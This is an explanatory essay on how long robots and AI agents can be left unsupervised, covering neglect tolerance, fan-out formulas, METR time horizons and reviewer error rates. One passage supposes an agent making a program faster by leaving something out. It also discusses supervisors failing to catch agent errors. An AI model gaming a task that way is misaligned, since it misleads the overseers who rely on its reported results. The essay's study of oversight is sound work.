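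All of this depends on the rover having a safe state to wait in. When wildfires closed JPL in January 2025, the team suspended operations for twelve days, and Perseverance still worked when they resumed. But stopping is safe only if the rover can move again. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. An AI agent may also lack a safe state. If it stops halfway through the charity's database migration, the donation page may not work until somebody finishes or reverses the change.

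### What the daily cycle costs

When a rover stops early, its next instructions may not arrive until the following sol. A drive that ends after 30 of its planned 200 metres can therefore waste most of a day, even if the cause turns out to be trivial. Recovering from a slipped drill often takes one or more sols. When Opportunity became stuck in a sand ripple in 2005, the team needed 39 sols of analysis and planning to get it out.

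*The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) cites studies finding that 48% of sols in three of Curiosity's science campaigns contributed little to the mission's objectives, and that nearly half of the sols in Perseverance's first three campaigns did not advance the campaign. Early field experiments suggest that more onboard autonomy would recover a considerable part of this time, though not all of it was lost to waiting for people.

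Until October 2023, the Perseverance team fixed the start time of each of the rover's activities in advance. If the team allowed an hour for a measurement that took 40 minutes, the rover could be idle for the other 20. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes software that now adjusts the schedule on board, using the actual length of each activity and current conditions, and reports much less idle time. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%.

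The cycle also needs many people. Lunokhod's two crews had about a dozen members in total. Perseverance's robotic operations team, which handles driving, the arm and sampling, has had up to 60 engineers, not counting the scientists who choose the targets. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 members left, which Maimone and colleagues count as 53.2% of the team. Because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of them. After the fires, many of those who remained took extra shifts to keep the daily plans going, and longer-term work slowed.

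## Measuring how long a robot can be left alone

The Perseverance rover needs dozens of people to supervise it. In the early 2000s, Michael Goodrich, Jacob Crandall and Dan Olsen, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, studied the opposite arrangement, in which one person supervises several robots. They wanted to use measurements of a single robot to predict how many robots a person could manage.

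Neglect tolerance is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long a person must attend to the robot to restore acceptable performance.

### Neglect as a chosen delay

When a supervisor turns from one robot to another, the first robot gets no response until the supervisor returns. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, treat this as a time delay that the supervisor chooses. They conclude that methods developed for long delays suit robots that will be left alone for a long time, and methods for short delays suit robots left alone briefly.

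They built a system on this principle for small wheeled robots. The operator could steer a robot with a joystick, give it waypoints or let it wander by itself, switching between these modes depending on how long the robot would be left alone. But more autonomous robots could generally handle fewer kinds of task.

The comparison with delay is not exact. A supervisor who has been busy elsewhere can come back at any moment, whereas an operator on a slow link cannot shorten the delay. But the supervisor must first work out what has happened in the meantime, while the operator has kept thinking about the same robot.

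### From two curves to a number of robots

The neglect curve plots a robot's performance against the time since a person last attended to it. The curve drops almost vertically for a robot that a person steers directly, and is flat, though often at a lower level, for a fully autonomous one. Most robots fall in between. A second curve shows how performance recovers once the person returns. It may stay flat or even keep falling for the first few seconds, while the person works out the robot's situation.

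To get numbers from the curves, a designer has to choose the lowest acceptable performance. Neglect tolerance (NT) is the time the first curve takes to fall to that threshold. Interaction time (IT) is the time the second curve takes to climb back to its peak. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine the two:

attention demand = IT/(IT + NT)

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

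Attention demand is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working at once. It equals NT/IT + 1, where NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. The ratio NT/IT is the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first is alone, and the 1 counts the first robot.

Suppose a robot works at 90% of its capacity just after receiving attention, then loses one percentage point a second. When the supervisor returns, they need 5 seconds to understand the situation, and performance stays constant during that time. It then rises four points a second until it reaches 90% again. The table shows how the results depend on the threshold.

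| Threshold | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect tolerance (seconds) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Interaction time (seconds) | 7.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Attention demand | 43% | 33% | 27% | 25% |
| Fan-out | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Average performance of each robot | 84% | 78% | 68% | 58% |

Lowering the threshold from 70% to 30% triples the neglect tolerance but adds only one robot, because a robot that has deteriorated further takes longer to put right. The extra robot doesn't increase the total work, since three robots averaging 78% do about as much as four averaging 58% (3 × 78 = 234, against 4 × 58 = 232). A fan-out figure therefore means little without its threshold.

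A longer neglect tolerance can also be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it just by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but the supervisor could spend all the time saved on writing the instructions.

### Measuring the curves

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues measured both curves in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), with 40 students who guided simulated robots through mazes. They compared three methods of control. With a joystick, the student steered while the robot avoided obstacles. With point-to-point control, the student told the robot what to do at the next junction. With scripted control, the student laid out a series of waypoints. They measured performance as the robot's speed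 toward its goal, as a share of its top speed, so a robot going the wrong way scored below zero.

The experimenters needed to control how long each robot went without attention. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the software locked it for a set time, between 5 and 60 seconds depending on the method. Meanwhile, the student guided a second robot or did two-digit arithmetic.

In a moderately complex maze, scripted robots still performed at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots under the other two methods had fallen to or near zero. Joystick control brought a robot back to its peak fastest but needed almost constant attention to keep average performance at 30%.

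Eight students then guided a real robot through a condemned building, with Tetris as their second task. Here, point-to-point control had higher peak performance than scripted control, but its performance still fell faster under neglect. The robot could not determine its exact position, so it could misplace the waypoints a student had marked on the map. Neglect tolerance measured in a simulator may therefore not hold for a real robot.

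### Races with eighteen robots

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tried to measure fan-out directly. They gave people more robots than they could use and counted how many were active on average.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect tolerance (NT) by giving a robot a random starting point and goal, then timing how long it made progress. The results were too high because, in practice, users redirected robots heading for a dead end and set nearby goals when they did not trust the robots with distant ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their new formula is fan-out = AT/IT, where IT is interaction time. It matches the earlier formula if the robot keeps working while the person attends to it, because AT then equals NT + IT.

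Some of the first participants took their payment without trying hard, so Olsen and Wood held races with cash prizes for groups of eight. Each person used 18 simulated robots to find 10 targets in a maze that stayed hidden until a robot explored it. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, bouncing robots could get around small obstacles, and planning robots found a path around anything within sensor range. All three types had the same controls.

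Interaction time is hard to observe because the operator spends much of it thinking. Olsen and Wood instead calculated "interaction effort", the activity time divided by the measured fan-out. If their formula is right, this figure should depend on the controls and not on the type of robot.

| | Simple | Bouncing | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense obstacles: active robots | 1.46 | 2.94 | 5.11 |
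| Dense obstacles: interaction effort | 3.06 | 2.77 | 2.88 |
| Fewer obstacles: active robots | 1.84 | 3.36 | 9.09 |
| Fewer obstacles: interaction effort | 2.88 | 3.38 | 2.69 |
| Dense obstacles, small display: active robots | 1.12 | 2.47 | 3.97 |
| Dense obstacles, small display: interaction effort | 4.48 | 3.47 | 3.63 |

With the full-sized display, interaction effort did not differ significantly between robot types. With the small display, people had to scroll around the maze, which raised interaction effort by 25% to 46%.

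This supports the formula less than it seems to. Activity time divided by the number of active robots is the average time between commands. With dense obstacles, a command kept a planning robot active for an average of 14.42 units of time, apparently seconds, and 5.11 robots were active, so people must have given a command about every 14.42 ÷ 5.11 = 2.8 seconds. The races show that people gave commands at a similar pace whichever robots they had, but they don't measure interaction time separately.

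In another race, when bouncing robots moved five times as fast, the number of active robots fell from 4.44 to 1.62, and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood suggest that people with fewer active robots spend less time monitoring them and switching between them. If so, interaction time would grow with team size, and measurements from a single robot would overestimate fan-out.

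### Robots that have to wait

The formula NT/IT + 1 also assumes that robots need help one at a time, in rotation. In the example with a 30% threshold, each robot needs 20 seconds of attention after every 60 seconds alone, so four robots take up the supervisor's entire 80-second cycle. If two need help at the same time, one has to wait, and the supervisor has no spare time to catch up.

The next table uses these same averages, but both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. The figures come from a standard queueing calculation, which assumes that a robot stops when it needs help and restarts only when the supervisor has finished with it.

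| Robots in the team | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for attention (seconds) | 0 | 5 | 21 | 47 | 81 |
| Robots working, on average | 0.75 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

In a perfect rotation, three of the four robots would be working at any time while the supervisor attended to the fourth. With random timing, an average of only 2.4 work at once, and doubling the team to eight raises the average to 3.

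Mary Cummings, an engineer then at MIT, and colleagues corrected the formula by adding the waiting time, WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With a wait of 21 seconds, the predicted fan-out falls from 4 to 60/(20 + 21) + 1, or about 2.5.

A robot may wait for help for several reasons. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, distinguish waiting in a queue behind other robots from waiting because the supervisor has lost track of a robot's situation. A robot may be stuck for some time before the supervisor notices, even if no other robot needs help. A robot may also wait during the interaction itself.

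Software can direct the supervisor to the robot that most needs help. Olsen and Goodrich warn that if the software ranks robots by lack of progress, it may keep presenting one with a broken wheel that the supervisor would do better to abandon. They add that the supervisor may take longer to understand the situation when software chooses the robot, because the reason for the choice is unclear.

### Testing the correction

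Crandall and Cummings tested the formulas with 12 people, who supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze before it "blew up" and destroyed any robot still inside. To pick up an object, the supervisor had to find a city on a map of the United States, which simulated identifying something in a camera picture. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

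Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched more of the objects deep in the maze. They also lost more robots than the smaller teams did. Performance peaked between four and six robots.

The original formula's fan-out predictions rose almost linearly with the number of robots. They fell between four and six only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight. The predictions varied because the measured neglect tolerance depended on how busy the supervisors were. With two robots, supervisors had time to adjust routes and often intervened before a robot needed it, but with eight they usually left a robot alone until it reached its goal.

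The corrected formula gave similar predictions from every team size, because longer waits offset the longer neglect tolerance. But the predictions were all below the observed four to six robots, so the correction was too large in this experiment. None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings compared was consistently right.

Supervisors also chose the wrong robot to help more often as the team grew, and an average waiting time can't fully describe this problem. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) replaces the formula with a simulation. It uses records of how vehicles behave with and without attention, how long the supervisor takes to switch between them, and which one the supervisor chooses next. The simulation can show how a change to the display or the vehicles might affect the whole team, but it requires much more data than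 two averages.

### Robots that differ or depend on each other

All versions of the fan-out formula assume that the robots are alike and independent. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's.

For a mixed team, they replace the formula with a test of whether each robot's neglect tolerance is long enough for the supervisor to attend to all the others. Suppose three robots each need 20 seconds of attention. Two can work alone for 60 seconds, but the third can manage only 15. Attending to the first two takes 40 seconds, so the third will fall below the threshold, even though the average neglect tolerance is 45 seconds.

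They also tested predictions for teams of three robots. Some robots were under point-to-point control, and others explored a chosen region by themselves. The predictions were based on measurements from 13 people, and another 24 people supervised the teams. The predicted completion times were close to the real ones in simple mazes, but in complex mazes, teams made up mostly or entirely of point-to-point robots finished much faster than predicted.

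These robots were not fully independent, because any of them could collect any target. The supervisors could therefore station robots in different parts of the maze and ignore each one until a target appeared nearby. Dependence can also reduce fan-out. If two robots carry a beam together and one gets stuck, both stop.

### How many vehicles people have managed

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares studies in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 vehicles, almost all of them simulated aircraft or missiles. In every study, automation handled the basic flying. People managed four or five vehicles when they had some help with navigation and the computer proposed mission decisions for them to approve.

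The studies with eight or more vehicles used more automation, which either handled navigation alone or acted unless the person objected. The highest figure, 12, came from Tomahawk missiles, which fly fast and only one way, leaving a person little time to do more than choose targets. The reviewers estimated the levels of automation afterwards. Most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, so the figures do not share a common threshold.

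Their review also describes a model of drones attacking air defences. The model penalised fuel use, missed targets and delays. With realistic human delays, the best number was two to four drones per person, and performance fell significantly beyond about five.

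## Measuring how long an AI agent can be left alone

A supervisor can see on a map whether a drone is still on course. An AI agent can appear to be working for an hour while it builds the wrong thing, so its neglect tolerance needs a different definition. One option is to count the runs in which the agent's work is still sound after a given time alone. If an agent attempts the same kind of task 100 times and its work is still sound after 40 minutes alone in 90 of them, its neglect tolerance at a 90% threshold is 40 minutes. Its interaction time is how long the supervisor then spends reading, testing, correcting and giving instructions before leaving it alone again.

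The supervisor also has to decide what counts as sound. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The same work might be acceptable as a first draft, so the same agent can have a long neglect tolerance for drafts and almost none for finished reports.

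Nobody seems to have published both quantities for the same agent. The nearest figures come from tests of how difficult a task an agent can finish and from records of how people use agents.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

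1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed and estimates the times it cannot measure.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR scores the results automatically.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has this form:

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

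Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold a year.

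The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's older tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimated horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

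### Why a 27-hour horizon does not mean 27 hours alone

Time horizons are measured by how many hours a task takes a person. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a 27-hour task in 5.4 hours.

A supervisor would also rarely accept a 50% chance of failure. METR publishes 80% horizons too, which are much shorter. In the first half of 2026, the most advanced model had an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes. The table extends METR's curve to higher success rates for a model with that 80% horizon and a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

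| Chance of success | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time for the task | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 19 seconds |

The last three figures are extrapolations that depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so the true 90% and 95% horizons could lie almost anywhere in that range. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

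The average also hides differences between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who knew which tasks were in which group could leave the agent alone with some of them and do the others themselves.

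An agent can also run usefully for longer than its horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent could work through such a list for days, and a mistake in one problem would not affect the others. But if each step depends on the last, as in the charity's database migration, one early mistake can ruin everything after it.

Finally, the horizon does not include the supervisor's time. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In ordinary work, a supervisor has to explain the task, answer questions and judge the result. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people score their work as a whole. The November tests also included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's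 staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

### What Claude Code's users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at running time instead of difficulty. It analyses how long Claude Code works in a turn before it stops. A turn can end because the agent has finished or has a question, or because the user interrupts.

| | Earlier or newer | Later or more experienced |
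|---|---|---|
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 (September 2025, January 2026) | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |
| Sessions with full automatic approval (under 50 sessions of experience, about 750) | 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts (about 10 sessions of experience, many more) | 5% | About 9% |

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, so the growth came from a small number of long runs. The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model appeared. Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That is plausible, but the length of a turn does not measure the quality of the work, and users may have reserved longer runs for easier or less important tasks.

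Experienced users let more actions run without manual approval, but they also interrupt the agent more often. This makes sense if they have stopped checking each action in advance and instead watch for signs of trouble. A new user who reviews each command before it runs has less need to interrupt, because refusing the next command also stops the agent. The two figures therefore reflect a change in how users supervise, and neither alone shows whether they supervise more or less closely.

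On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. These questions end the agent's time alone, but they may also prevent an hour of work on a wrong assumption. An agent that never asks will have longer turns without being safer to leave alone.

The length of these turns gives only a lower limit on neglect tolerance. If the agent finishes a task correctly in 45 seconds, its supervisor learns that it could work alone for at least 45 seconds, but not whether it would have kept working correctly for an hour. The approval figures predate auto mode, so they probably no longer describe typical use.

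### How many agents people run at once

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at a time. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that total agent running time was less than total human working time until June, and that more researchers were running four or more agents at once.

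A ratio of 3.1 may not correspond to a fan-out of about three. It amounts to 3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours of running time per researcher per day, which is about what one agent would accumulate by running day and night. The count of four or more agents includes subagents, which are started by other agents, so a researcher may deal only with the lead agent and never look at the others. Running time also includes failed attempts and unused work, whereas fan-out counts only machines that are working acceptably.

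In six months of OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in a later edition of the data, published in November, agents completed 46% of 2-to-4-hour research tasks without help. Results varied widely by kind of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model.

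On these figures, a horizon for OpenAI's own research would be a few hours at most, far below METR's 27. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Real research is less tidy than benchmark tasks and depends more on knowledge that the agent lacks. Part of the gap may also come from researchers stepping in when the agent would have recovered by itself, so that a task it could have finished alone counts as one that needed help. A supervisor planning a day's work should still trust figures from similar work over a benchmark.

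### Longer runs, longer reviews

Suppose an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention. The formula from the robot experiments gives 30/10 + 1 = 4 agents per person. A better model extends the runs to 120 minutes. If the agent produces four times as much code in that time, and the supervisor reads all of it, the review takes 40 minutes. One person can then run 120/40 + 1 agents, which is still 4.

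The next table adds a case in which the longer run needs only 20 minutes of review. The waiting times come from the same queueing calculation used for the robots.

| | Short runs | Long runs | Long runs, quicker review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone (minutes) | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Attention (minutes) | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Agents per person | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Average wait for the supervisor (minutes) | 10 | 42 | 32 |

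The long runs give a person with a single agent two free hours at a time, which is long enough for other work, instead of half an hour, although the agent takes a quarter of their time in both cases. But a mistake in the first few minutes can waste two hours. A finished agent also waits four times as long for its supervisor, because the reviews ahead of it in the queue are longer.

Whether review time grows in proportion to run time depends on the task. If the agent's task is to make a program faster, the supervisor can time the program, which takes no longer after a two-hour run than after a short one. The supervisor would still need to check that the agent had not made the program faster by leaving something out. A large new feature has no such quick test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the record of an agent's run is long, accumulates quickly and is spread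 over parts that can change or disappear. The supervisor may then be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan.

Agents that ask questions add to the queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who can answer at most one question at a time. In one example, a coding agent building a daily sales report stops to ask which time zone defines a business day, while a second agent waits to ask its own question. If the first agent could have found the answer in the company's files, it has delayed the second unnecessarily. The right moment to ask therefore depends on what the other agents need, which cannot be learned by testing one agent alone.

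### What to record

A team could measure both quantities for its own agents by adapting the robot experiments:

1. Choose one kind of task, and write down what counts as acceptable before any agent starts.
2. Give each run a random time alone, such as 10, 30, 60 or 120 minutes. Keep the supervisor away until then, as Crandall and Goodrich did by locking their robots.
3. Save a copy of the work at that moment, and have somebody grade it who does not know how long the agent worked.
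4. Time the supervisor's active work, from opening the run until the agent can continue alone. Include writing instructions, reading, testing and fixing, but leave out breaks.
5. Record separately how long the agent waited before the supervisor turned to it.
6. Note why each run stopped: because the agent finished, asked a question, hit a block or reached the time limit.
7. Repeat the test with as many agents as one person would normally run, because busy supervisors intervene later and choose differently.

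Suppose the team grades 50 runs for each length of time.

| Minutes alone | 10 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable runs out of 50 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 31 |
| Share | 98% | 92% | 84% | 62% |

At a 90% threshold, the neglect tolerance lies between 30 and 60 minutes, and linear interpolation gives about 38 minutes. If the supervisor needs 12 minutes of active work to correct a run, the fan-out is 38/12 + 1, or about 4. These estimates are uncertain because 46 successes out of 50 are consistent with a true success rate from about 81% to 97%. The team would need several hundred runs to distinguish a neglect tolerance of 30 minutes from one of 45.

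If an agent successfully finishes its task in 20 minutes, the run should not count as a failure at 60 minutes, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have stayed on track for that long. Using tasks that last longer than the longest test period avoids this problem. Runs that end with the agent asking a question should be counted separately, because the agent is idle but not doing any damage.

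METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured active human time. Each participant worked with a randomly assigned model and had eight hours of active time to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This measure is broader than interaction time because it includes work that people did themselves, but the pilot shows that researchers can count a person's active hours separately from the hours the agent runs.

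### Errors that nobody finds

All these measurements depend on somebody noticing when the work goes wrong. An operator can see that a robot is stuck against a wall, but a faulty refund rule can pass every test. If the reviewer misses the fault, the log shows a successful run, and the agent's neglect tolerance looks longer than it is.

Take 100 runs of 30 minutes each, or 3,000 minutes in all. Suppose 20 of them contain a serious error, and the reviewer finds 12. The log shows one error every 250 minutes, when the true figure is one every 150. In general:

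recorded time between errors = true time between errors ÷ share of errors found

Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of individual dangerous commands. At that rate, the recorded time would be more than seven times the true time. The catch rate for finished work may be quite different, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people approved wrong answers from a web agent.

Hurried reviews distort both inputs to the fan-out formula. If the supervisor of the 30-minute agent cuts the review from 10 minutes to 5, the calculated fan-out rises from 4 to 7. The shorter review also finds fewer errors, which makes the neglect tolerance seem longer and raises fan-out further. A team that tracked only fan-out would conclude that its supervision had improved.

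The team can estimate how many errors it misses by having a second person review the same runs independently. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, 6 of which the first also found. The first reviewer's catch rate is then about 60%, so the total is probably about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same subtle errors. The team can also make an estimate by planting known errors in finished work. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and somebody has to remove them afterwards.

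Some errors will come to light only weeks later, when a customer complains or another program fails. The team should trace each one to the run that caused it and correct that run's grade. Until these errors have had time to surface, a measured neglect tolerance is an upper estimate.

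## Noticing failures and taking over

To correct a failure, a supervisor has to notice it and know enough about the work to take over. Both are hardest when the machine is reliable, because the supervisor sees few failures and gets little practice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plant operators.

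### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. In a highly automated plant, the operator's job is usually to watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. The operator must still handle the rare, difficult cases, but without the practice that routine work used to provide.

Operators who only watch lose manual skill first. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments. Under an inexperienced operator, the output swings around the target, much as a robot arm does when its operator overcorrects under a time delay. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without practice. A once-skilled operator who has only watched for months may therefore make the output swing after taking over, and then struggle to tell whether the original fault or their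 own corrections caused it.

Knowledge of the plant also fades, and people learn it properly only by operating the plant and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a plant by hand.

The operator also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A supervisor who must take over at once does not have that time.

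The same can happen with an AI agent. Suppose the charity's agent gets stuck after splitting 30,000 of the 52,000 donors' names. A programmer doing the migration by hand would know which records had changed and whether the donation page still used the old field. The supervisor has to find out, and should pause the agent first so that it doesn't change anything else.

Noticing the failure is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

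Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradual engine failure, so the pilot did not notice it. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

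Some operators saw the problem themselves. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

### Automation failures in the laboratory

Kaber and Endsley tested how different divisions of work affect recovery from a failure. Students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The boxes moved at different speeds and nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

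The researchers divided the task into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning these functions to the student, the computer or both. These levels differ from Sheridan and Verplank's ten, and the table shows five of them. The researchers use "supervisory control" more narrowly than usual, for a level at which the computer does everything unless the person steps in.

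| Level | Generating options | Selecting an option | Implementing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students each completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and each time the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked what the student had seen, what it meant and what would happen next. These questions measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on.

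Students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. But after a failure, those who had used batch processing or automated decision making took longer to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Both of these levels of automation let students queue boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley think students who were planning ahead paid less attention to what was happening at the time, including the failure.

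The awareness results do not fit the simplest version of Bainbridge's argument. Students understood the state of the task better when the computer made or shared the selection, probably because they had less to do. This included the students using automated decision making, who still recovered badly. Knowing the state of the task may therefore be of limited use to someone who has stopped doing the work.

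The evidence for any single level is thin. Sixty trials included failures, so if the researchers spread them evenly, each level had only six. The students also faced three failures in ten minutes, so they had reason to expect the next one and no time to lose their skills. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) apparently reports the same experiment, so it adds little independent support. It concludes that automating implementation helps most during normal operation but harms recovery.

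Kaber, Onal and Endsley found a similar trade-off in 2000 with a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear materials. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while everything worked. When the automation failed, operators controlled the robot better if an intermediate level of automation had kept them involved.

Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which reviews decades of such experiments, treats it as a general finding. The report adds that automation frees people to do other work, which makes them less likely to be watching when the automation fails.

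### Boredom over longer sessions

Ten-minute trials are too short to show what happens when a supervisor has nothing to do for most of an afternoon. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had people supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles largely organised themselves and needed human input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

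Participants became less able to keep their attention on the task as the session went on, but they generally responded faster to events generated by the system. A quick response to a prompt is therefore poor evidence that a supervisor has been watching between prompts, and a supervisor who isn't watching would miss a failure that triggers no prompt.

Distraction did not always hurt performance. In related work in Cummings's laboratory, some of the best performers stayed intensely focused, while others coped with boredom by switching their attention back and forth. A supervisor who looks away but checks back regularly may do better than one who stares at the screen without taking anything in.

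Researchers disagree about why attention declines, and *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) contrasts two explanations. Peter Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and make them feel they have no control. Joel Warm and his colleagues blame automation itself, because it turns an active controller into a monitor however good the display is. A better interface could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but if Warm is right, the supervisor needs something to do besides monitoring. Military drone missions are often monotonous too, so boredom is not confined to the laboratory.

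### When the mistake is on the screen

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, separated how often an agent does something problematic from whether its supervisor corrects it. Other studies often combine the two. Forty-eight people supervised an agent on live websites. The study compared four oversight strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely the person stayed involved.

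The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than whether they could correct the ones they saw. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they less clearly improved successful intervention. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

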